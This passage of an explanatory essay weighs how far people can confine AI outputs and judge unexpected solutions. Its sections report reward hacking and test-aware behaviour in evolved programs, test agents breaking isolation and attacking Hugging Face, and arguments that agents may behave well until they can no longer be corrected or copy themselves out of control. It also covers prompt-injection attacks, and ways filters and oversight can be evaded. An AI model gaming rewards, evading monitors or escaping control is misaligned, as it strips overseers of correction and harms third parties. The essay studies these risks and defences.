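Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

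### Move 37

The best-known example of a good move that experts did not expect comes from the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Lee had won 18 world titles in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo first learned from the games of strong human players. It then played against versions of itself and was rewarded for winning, so its later training did not depend on anyone's opinion of its moves.

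AlphaGo won the first game and played black in the second, on 10 March. On move 37, it abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a lone white stone. Players usually contest the sides on the third and fourth lines, because a stone further in tends to let the opponent take secure territory between it and the edge.

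The commentators could not begin to judge the move's merits, according to a Wired report quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016). Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play that move. Lee took unusually long to reply. He resigned the game after 211 moves and eventually lost the match 4–1.

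Google put the chance that a human would play Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 whose base policy gave the move that probability would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing it.

Lee later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Move 37 convinced him it was creative. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* calls the move pivotal and says it upended centuries of traditional wisdom. DeepMind is not a neutral judge of its own system, and one win cannot show how much a single move contributed to it. The professional player An Younggil admired Lee's reply to the move and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. The win is better evidence for AlphaGo's play as a whole than for Move 37.

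In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, Move 78, which also had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning did not reflect the mistake until about move 87. Several of the moves it played after that were the blunders they appeared to be. When AlphaGo made a strange move that week, viewers could not be sure whether it was a discovery or an error, but they had much better evidence by the end of the game.

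### Why Go is a favourable case

The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and winning was all that DeepMind wanted from AlphaGo in its Seoul match. Losing a game also harms no one, so AlphaGo could lose an enormous number of games in training and learn from each one, under the same rules it would face in the match. A reader commenting on a later critique of Silver and Sutton's essay argued that reinforcement learning reached superhuman play partly because games like these are easy to protect against reward hacking.

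The hospital has none of these advantages. It might perform 400 operations in the week it tries the plan without fixed rooms. Suppose serious harm normally follows 1 operation in 2,000, and the plan doubles this to 1 in 1,000. The hospital would have about a 67% chance of a week without serious harm, compared with 82% under its old timetable. The manager would therefore learn very little from a good week about whether the plan is dangerous, although she could learn quite a lot about delays.

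### An antenna and an antibiotic

Outside games, engineers can sometimes get the same benefits by testing a strange design before anyone depends on it. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center used an evolutionary algorithm to design an antenna for the agency's ST5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006. The algorithm generated many bent-wire shapes, simulated how well each would send and receive signals, and altered the best ones to make new shapes. The results looked like twisted paperclips, and an engineer would have been unlikely to draw them.

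The team built the antennas and measured them. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team evolved a new design in about a month, and that version flew. Nobody had to explain why a particular bend was there, because the measurements covered what the antenna had to do.

In a more recent case, from medicine, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported in August 2025 that they had used generative AI to design antibiotics unlike existing ones. Their models generated more than 29 million molecules as candidate drugs against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers used software to discard those that seemed inactive, toxic or too similar to known antibiotics, then made and tested 22 of the rest. Six were strongly active against drug-resistant bacteria in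 a laboratory dish, and the best cleared a skin infection in mice.

Even after the filtering, sixteen of the 22 molecules did not do well enough. These failures did little harm because they happened in a dish. A drug can also clear an infection in mice and still be useless or harmful in people.

These cases support judging unfamiliar ideas by results, but they offer much less support for letting a system act. The evolutionary algorithm only proposed shapes, and the generative models only molecules. People decided what to build, where to test it and when to stop. Likewise, engineers tested AlphaEvolve's formula for Google's data centres on past workloads before using it.

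### Surprises nobody wanted

A search for high scores can also find solutions that are useless or dangerous. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, stories they had mostly told one another and not published. These anecdotes show how varied such surprises can be, but not how common they are.

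In one account, students entered programs in a contest to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, where the first to get five in a row won. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one had been evolved, and it played moves absurdly far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to store a board large enough to include those moves and crashed, so the evolved program won by forfeit. The rules of the game were as exact as those of Go, but they did not cover this weakness in the programs that played it.

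Another researcher evolved a controller for a system that brakes aircraft as they land, aiming to stop each aircraft with as little force as possible. Evolution quickly found controllers with perfect scores. These controllers applied a force that would have torn a real aircraft apart, but the simulator could not represent such a large number and recorded it as zero.

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying computer programs, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate rose. The surviving programs responded to cues present only in the test, so they did not copy themselves there but did so quickly once back in the main population. After Ofria made the test look like the main environment, some programs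 evolved to copy themselves quickly only some of the time, which let them pass some tests.

These programs could not plan to deceive anyone. Ofria removed the mutants that copied quickly during the test, so those left behaved differently outside it. A developer who repeatedly discards AI systems that fail a safety test could unintentionally select for the same pattern.

Unwanted solutions have affected computers outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to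 understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents' motive is inferred from what they did and wrote, so it is less certain than the break-in itself. Agents being tested for hacking are also more likely to hack than a system that schedules operations. Even so, the incident complicates the case for judging systems by results, because the agents put effort into learning about the measurement and an outside company bore the consequences. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible.

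### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, answered Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn largely from experience, but disagrees that measured consequences, adjusted by user feedback, would make them do what people want.

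An agent can score well on any measurement without achieving what it was meant to measure. A fitness agent rewarded for the steps on a wearable tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and an agent rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results can bribe the examiner. User feedback has the same problem, since an agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback or interfere with how it is recorded.

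Byrnes thinks adjustable weights do not solve this either. The slower process might be able to choose among a hundred measurements and give each any weight, but if every combination rewards some dangerous behaviour in a capable enough agent, choosing a different one only changes which danger people face. He invites anyone who thinks they have a safe reward function to write it down, and says he will show how to game it. His challenge does not prove that no safe function exists, but Silver and Sutton describe their reward in too little detail for anyone to test it.

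Even a perfect reward may not be enough when a plan is new. Many agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of the reward each will bring. Training makes this estimate accurate for familiar plans, but it may be badly wrong for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Normally the agent carries out the plan, receives less reward than it expected and corrects its estimate. If the plan was to copy itself onto computers outside its developers' control, the correction comes too late to prevent the copying.

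Developers currently deal with such failures by training an agent, watching what it does, turning it off if they dislike the result, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems. He thinks it will eventually fail because an agent good enough at planning will take the developers into account. If they are likely to turn it off when they discover its goals, it will plan around that, and might behave well until they can no longer correct it.

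If Byrnes is right, a long record of successful corrections would be poor evidence about later systems. Ofria's programs show that a test can stop working even when the thing being tested does no planning. In the July incident, agents caused harm outside a test, but OpenAI identified them and moved to contain them, so the incident does not show the irreversible failure that Byrnes predicts.

### Whether people could correct the reward in time

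Silver had already discussed the paperclip example on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as it detected that its paperclips were causing distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes objects that a developer has to turn "human well-being" into something a computer can measure, and a capable agent might then change the signals of distress without relieving the distress itself.

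Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and he has questioned the fear of AI more generally. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AI systems, which do not yet exist in the form people fear, or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that people can reason about systems that do not exist yet by studying the algorithms, as Silver and Sutton do throughout their essay. In September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton said that politics was partly responsible for public fear of AI and proposed "decentralized cooperation" as a sturdier basis for the future than a common purpose. Cooperation might well limit what any one system can do, but a developer would still need to decide what to reward.

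A commenter on Byrnes's post gave a more technical answer, arguing that reward hacking makes AI systems less useful as well as less safe. An agent that learns to write convincing but wrong papers will not advance research, so companies may have to solve much of the problem before they can build extremely capable systems.

Byrnes replied that companies could get around this without giving an agent good goals. A person could press a reward button only after confirming that the work had succeeded, for example by waiting until the profits were in the bank. The agent might make its owner a lot of money, but its goal would still be to get the button pressed, not to improve the owner's welfare. That goal becomes dangerous once the agent can seize the button.

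He conceded that the button would not work for research on AI safety, because people would sometimes press it for arguments that were persuasive but wrong. The reader was more hopeful, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Wentworth and Christiano have a similar disagreement about verification, and it affects how far anyone can rely on results. The hospital can count late starts by Friday, but a flawed safety argument may not produce a bad result until a system is already in use.

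Rewarding an agent only for what it achieves in the next hour would reduce the danger, because the agent would gain nothing from a long scheme. Byrnes points out that this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and he considers MONA too limiting for the same reason. He suspects the most capable systems will need long-term goals. In his own research, he is looking for a reward function that would make an agent care about people for their own sake, as most people's instincts do. He thinks one probably exists, but says nobody, including him, knows how to write it.

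## How far a model's outputs can be confined to an approved set

If nobody knows how to write a reward that gives a system the right goals, developers can try to limit what it can do, whatever its goals are. A hard limit is meant to make unapproved outputs impossible, whereas quantilizers and penalties for deviating from a base policy only make them rare. The tightest hard limits largely succeed, but they leave the system very little to contribute.

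### Choosing from a menu

Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed one of the tightest limits. In *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015), he suggested asking people online to submit answers to a question and letting an AI pick the best. If the AI is switched off, an answer is chosen at random instead, so any answer the AI picks could also have been chosen without it. A commenter called this "multiple choice AI".

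Armstrong described a way to reward such a system in *Confirmed Selective Oracle*. The system picks from 1,000 stocks the one it expects to rise most over the coming year. A year later, somebody types in that stock's rank, and the system's only goal is to make this number small. Nobody has to define truth or accuracy, but the goal is unsafe in itself, because a system with any other influence on the world might manipulate the person entering the rank. Armstrong therefore wanted the system physically isolated, unable to ask clarifying questions, and completely reset between uses.

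*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and will give any answer that lets it escape. If the approved list contains no such answer, the best the system can do is choose the one that earns the most reward. People therefore have to judge every item on the list correctly, which is realistic for a hospital's twelve templates. Choosing among twelve templates also leaves little room for a persuasive message, because the choice conveys only about 3.6 bits of information, compared with about 395 bits for choosing one of the 80! orders in which the hospital could treat eighty patients.

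It also prevents the AI from contributing new ideas. Under Armstrong's version with online submissions, somebody might add the plan without fixed rooms to the menu, but the theatre manager would then have a plan that a stranger had written and no expert had assessed.

An AI's choice from a safe menu can still do harm, because announcing a prediction can make it come true. If the AI names a stock, investors may bid up its price. If it tells the manager that template 4 will cause the fewest delays, she may assign her best staff to that day. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears the AI's choice.

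Several safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one system for the first half of the answer and another for the second, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. But they have checked only the 32 possible halves, not the 1,024 combinations. If neither system is rewarded until both halves are in, the two may earn the most reward by jointly spelling out a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. For the same reason, a single system must maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a message over many answers.

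### Constrained decoding

When an approved set is too large to list, such as all valid booking commands, developers can describe the permitted strings with a grammar, a set of rules for building them. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, software removes the tokens that cannot lead to a permitted string and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Developers usually use this to make a model produce valid JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs.

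If the software works, nothing outside the approved set can come out. But the model may end up choosing a permitted string that it considered a poor choice. Suppose the only permitted strings are "ab" and "cd". The model starts with a 90% of the time and c 10% of the time. After a, it gives b a probability of only 0.01, because it nearly always wants to write something forbidden. After c, it gives d a probability of 0.9. Its own probabilities for the two permitted strings are

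P(ab) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and P(cd) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Of the two permitted strings, the model gives "cd" ten times the probability of "ab". Constrained decoding allows both "a" and "c" at the first step, since each can begin a permitted string, and the model picks "a" 90% of the time. Constrained decoding then allows only "b" and rescales its probability from 0.01 to 1, so the output is "ab" 90% of the time.

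| Output | Model alone | Model's preference among permitted strings | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| cd | 9.0% | 90.9% | 10% |
| Anything forbidden | 90.1% | – | 0% |

Suppose a hospital's approved commands are "cancel list", which cancels the day's operations, and "change nothing". Nine times out of ten, the model starts with "cancel" because its most likely output is "cancel nothing", which is not permitted. Constrained decoding allows only "list" after "cancel", so the model cancels the day's operations. Every output is an approved command, but the hospital would have been safer with a model that sometimes produced invalid commands.

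### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely, discard anything forbidden and try again. This gives "cd" about 91% of the time, but takes about ten attempts on average. If only one output in a million were permitted, it would take about a million attempts on average.

Software can avoid the wasted attempts if it knows how likely each token is to lead to a permitted ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule. If h is the probability that the model, left alone, will finish with a permitted string, the corrected probability of the next token v is

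p(v) × h(after v) / h(before v).

In the example, h is 0.01 after a, 0.9 after c, and 0.099 at the start. The corrected probability of a is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or about 9%, as it should be. But calculating h usually means adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible continuations.

Researchers have recently looked for ways to get a similar result with less computation. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, without example answers, to retrain the model so that it prefers good permitted outputs from the start. One part of the reward measures how probable an output is under the original model, given the input, and the other measures how well that model could reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored an average of 9.8 points higher than ordinary constrained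 decoding that takes the most likely permitted token at each step. Training on either part of the reward alone could leave the model worse than before.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, leave the model unchanged and train a small program to estimate h, the probability that an output will turn out to be valid. The program learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each marked valid or invalid. It bases its estimate on the next token and the position in the grammar, which the constraint software already tracks. In tests with one 7-billion-parameter model on 14 grammars for logical formulas, the corrected probabilities were about four to five times closer to the model's own, measured by KL divergence. The simpler of two versions took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for ordinary constrained decoding and 16.6 for a method that makes its corrections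 by repeated sampling. On database queries the gains were less consistent, and ordinary constrained decoding was still best for one query out of four.

An exact correction is possible for some simpler rules. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) covers models that fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. If a machine with a fixed number of states can check the rule, an algorithm can add up probabilities state by state and sample exactly from the model's current predictions, restricted to permitted strings.

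Most of these corrections restore the model's own preferences, which helps only if those preferences are good. A model whose own preferences favor canceling the list will still cancel it.

### What a required format costs

Forcing a model into a format might also make it reason less well. The latest evidence suggests that removing forbidden tokens is not the main problem. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the same prompt and prior reasoning, constrained decoding cannot make a permitted right answer less likely. Its probability changes from P to P/Z, where Z is the product of the shares of probability left after each removal and is never more than 1.

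In tests of eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained generation when the prompt and format were the same. The most reliable gains came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. Controlling the reasoning itself was riskier. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

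The theorem is less reassuring about safety than about exam scores. In the hospital example, constrained decoding raises the probability of the right command, "change nothing", from 9% to 10%, as the theorem predicts, but it also raises the probability of cancelling the list from 0.9% to 90%. An accuracy score counts malformed and wrong answers equally as failures, whereas a booking system ignores malformed commands and carries out valid but wrong ones.

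Asking a model for a format can reduce its accuracy more than enforcing the format does. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard mathematics problems and asked for either free reasoning or a detailed JSON answer with fields for each stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and its loss remained when Fan gave it four times the space. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, lost 5.3 points on harder competition problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

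*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. One of them was Haiku 4.5, which did very badly in Fan's test, so the loss probably depends heavily on the difficulty of the problems, the complexity of the format, and how much space the model has.

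Both teams found that models recover most of the loss if they reason freely first and put only the final answer into the required format. In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when the interface made it submit its answer directly, with no visible reasoning. A hospital that wants good choices from a menu should therefore let the model reason before it chooses. But that reasoning is free text, outside the approved set. If the manager reads a page of argument for template 4, the AI can influence her in many more ways than it could through its 3.6-bit answer alone.

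### Lists of permitted actions

Developers can restrict a software agent to an allowlist of actions, such as searching records, sending messages and running commands. One reason to do so is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that could have let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

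*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially strict defence called the action-selector pattern. The model reads a user's request and chooses one action from a fixed list, but never sees the action's result. For example, when a patient writes to a hospital, the model might show her the date of her operation, send her a form to change it, or connect her to a nurse. Instructions hidden in the hospital's records cannot affect the choice, because the model never reads the records.

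This protection makes the model much less flexible. The model cannot look up free slots and offer the patient the most suitable one, because it would have to read the search results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate their patterns with case studies but do not measure how many tasks an agent can no longer do under this pattern.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that allows more by separating planning from reading. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to email a patient her new appointment date, using the address in her referral letter. One model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program that finds the address, looks up the date and sends the email. A second model reads the letter and returns the address, but cannot use tools. An instruction hidden in the letter, such as one to send out the whole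 waiting list, cannot add a step to the program.

The letter could still make the second model return an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in software that records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each action. The hospital's policy might forbid sending patient data to an address found only in a letter. The guarantee covers only what such policies specify, and somebody has to write them. It also doesn't stop a false statement in the letter from appearing in a summary the clerk reads.

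On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes office work, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That seven-point drop is small enough for many uses. The drop is likely to be larger for requests such as "follow the instructions in the ward's email", where the agent can't plan the work until it has read the email.

### Approved steps and unapproved plans

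An agent can follow an allowlist at every step and still carry out a plan that nobody would approve. With 20 permitted commands and 10 steps, it has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³. A person checking one per second would need more than 300,000 years to check them all. Most real commands also take details such as a file name or a recipient, which makes the number far larger.

Suppose an agent is allowed to open a patient's file, write a summary and post to the staff noticeboard. Each action is routine, but together they can publish a diagnosis. The hospital could ban posting after opening a file, but that would also stop the agent from announcing a room change after checking a patient's record. A more precise rule, which CaMeL's data tracking makes possible, is to forbid patient data on the noticeboard, however many steps the data goes through first. This rules out a huge number of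 action sequences without listing them. A shield can do something similar when a system has few enough states for software to look ahead through all of them.

These methods require somebody to describe the bad outcome in advance. A guard that judges each step as it comes up doesn't need that description, but it may miss the combined effect of the steps. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such guards on an agent that operates a desktop computer. In the first test, the guards classified 324 individual actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and the best guard was right 79.9% of the time.

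A further test used 45 ordinary tasks, each with a safe solution and a tempting but harmful shortcut, such as overwriting unrelated content or giving too many people access to a file. Without a guard, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the best guard, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe ones stayed the same. The guard prevented two of the seventeen unsafe completions but did not help the agent find the safe solution in either case.

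Combining steps explains only part of the gap between the two tests. The guards were also much worse at judging individual actions taken from these tasks, where the danger depended on details of the computer's current state. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so the figures don't show how often agents cause such harm in everyday work. But a guard that judges four out of five isolated steps correctly may offer much less protection over a whole task.

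### Allowlists that permit everything

A single entry on an allowlist can permit almost anything. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command, and users can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking. A rule that allows only a command for listing files permits very little, but one that allows any use of Python lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

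Many users have written rules of the second kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice also permit any command. Anthropic doesn't say what the 43% is a share of, but it is most naturally read as a share of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who had created a rule for shell commands had in effect allowed any command.

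These users were not necessarily careless. A programmer who works in Python needs an agent that can run Python, and no short list separates the useful programs from the harmful ones. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Anthropic's newer automatic mode sets these broad rules aside and uses a classifier, a model trained to sort commands, to check each action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting this mode as safe, although outside testers contributed some of the evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. That may be a large improvement on a rule that permits everything, but the agent no longer has an approved set in the strict sense, because it can do anything the classifier does not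 flag as dangerous.

### What filters cannot guarantee

Anthropic's classifier is a filter, and theorists have asked whether any filter could be reliable enough to replace an approved set. A filter can easily enforce a rule about which words appear, but a rule about what a text means or what a program will do is much harder to enforce.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that the second kind of rule is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can always give the right answer. Suppose a model writes a program that performs a long calculation and, if the calculation ever ends, deletes the hospital's bookings. To judge whether the program is harmful, a filter has to determine whether the calculation ends, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every calculation.

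The result assumes that the model can write any program and that the filter must never accept a harmful program or reject a harmless one. A hospital can relax the second requirement by rejecting every program it can't show to be harmless. This could catch every harmful program, but it would also reject many good ones. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers don't have, but checking every possible run of a real program is still usually impractical.

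Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can ask for an answer in a secret code. If the model can encrypt its reply and the user can decrypt it, a filter without the key receives only meaningless characters. The filter could block any text it can't read, but a good enough code can look like ordinary text.

Users can also combine permitted outputs into something harmful. Suppose a hospital's chatbot must not reveal who had a particular operation. One user asks which ward treats patients after that operation, another asks what day it was last performed, and a third asks who was admitted to the ward that day. A filter might reasonably allow each answer, but anyone with all three may be able to identify the patient. This assumes that the users know how to divide the question and combine the answers, and that the filter judges each answer separately. Keeping a record of earlier questions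 helps against one user, but less against several who share what they learn.

A filter may also fail because it has less computing power than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters on requests to a model. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that people can make time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a filter with less computing time can't distinguish the disguised request from an ordinary one.

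Ball and colleagues prove only that some models have this weakness. They also show that filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable in one setting, again under cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone, and that its judgment has to be part of its intelligence. Most users do not hide requests in cryptographic puzzles, and a filter that stops 93% of attacks is still worth having. The theorems matter most when a single failure would be intolerable, or when the model itself can look for ways to get past the filter.

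In narrow domains, a model's outputs can often still be confined to an approved set. Suppose a booking system accepts only a room, a surgeon and a starting time. With ten rooms, forty surgeons and eight starting times, there are 3,200 possible entries, and a program can check them all. An entry contains no program to analyse and has little space for a coded message. The hospital still needs a rule for combinations of entries, such as no surgeon being in two rooms at once, but a computer can check that for any finished timetable.

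### Which tasks can be confined

People can reliably confine a system to approved outputs when they can describe every output that matters and each output has much the same effect whenever the system uses it. Choosing a template, sending a patient's message to one of five departments and filling in a form with fixed fields all nearly meet these conditions. If the system makes many choices, people also need a rule that covers the choices together and a way to keep any free-text reasoning from anyone who might act on it.

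Giving advice, writing software and operating a general-purpose computer do not meet these conditions. The same sentence can help one reader and mislead another, and the same command can delete a scratch file or the only copy of a patient's records. A grammar can guarantee that a sentence or command is well formed, but developers cannot restrict the system to a list of acceptable ones without removing most of its usefulness.

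For such tasks, developers can instead confine the effects of an agent's programs by running them on a machine with no network connection and no patient data, so that a harmful program has little to damage. Nobody has to approve the programs, but the protection depends on the isolation holding, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Isolation also gives no protection once someone copies the results out and uses them.

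The hospital's timetable falls between these cases. Because it has fixed fields, software can enforce a rule about staff hours, equipment and recovery beds, but the approved set then includes plans the manager has never considered. If she wants to approve each new kind of plan herself, she has to judge arrangements she has never seen working.

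## How well people judge solutions they did not expect

The theatre manager could misjudge the plan without fixed rooms in two ways. She might sign it unread because it was the thirty-eighth draft of the morning, or she might study it all afternoon and still be unable to tell whether it would work. A lighter workload would make her more likely to read the plan, but would not give her experience of a hospital that runs this way.

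### Approving without looking

Before Anthropic made automatic mode the default in Claude Code, it ran an experiment on how carefully people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

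Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command they were shown, while the classifier behind automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue probably explains some of the testers' decline, though people who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach fifty. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even testers who had just started let through about five in six dangerous commands.

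Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. If testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of them, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot too.

People can fail to react even to a danger that takes no special training to recognise. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

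### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had none of their own code to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Developers protecting their own files might do better. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic does not report a false rejection rate for this experiment. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that in the company's own use the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a set of proposed changes has not necessarily agreed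 to let it overwrite a project's shared history.

A careful user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. After the experiment, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It used a model to grade how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

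This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of every 10,000 automatic ones, those percentages would mean about six harmful sessions in every 10,000 with manual approval and about ten in automatic mode.

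### Single requests and whole plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only three requests in a hundred were bad, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

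Users treat plans very differently from permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they describe what the agent is trying to achieve, so a user can compare that with what she wanted. With a single command, she may have to work out its purpose herself.

A high rejection rate suggests that people are paying attention, but it does not show that they judge plans well. They may reject a plan because Claude misunderstood them, or because they would rather do the work another way. Anthropic does not say whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. Spotting a dangerous command that any programmer would recognise is also much easier than judging a plan unlike anything the reviewer has seen.

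### Rating ideas that nobody has tried

Experiments with research ideas show more clearly how experts judge unfamiliar proposals. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a study that asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal whether a person or the AI had produced them.

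Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the AI's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a small to medium effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The people who wrote the human ideas probably did not offer their best work. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

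The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to a major conference in 2024, who could see experimental results, agreed 71.9% of the time.

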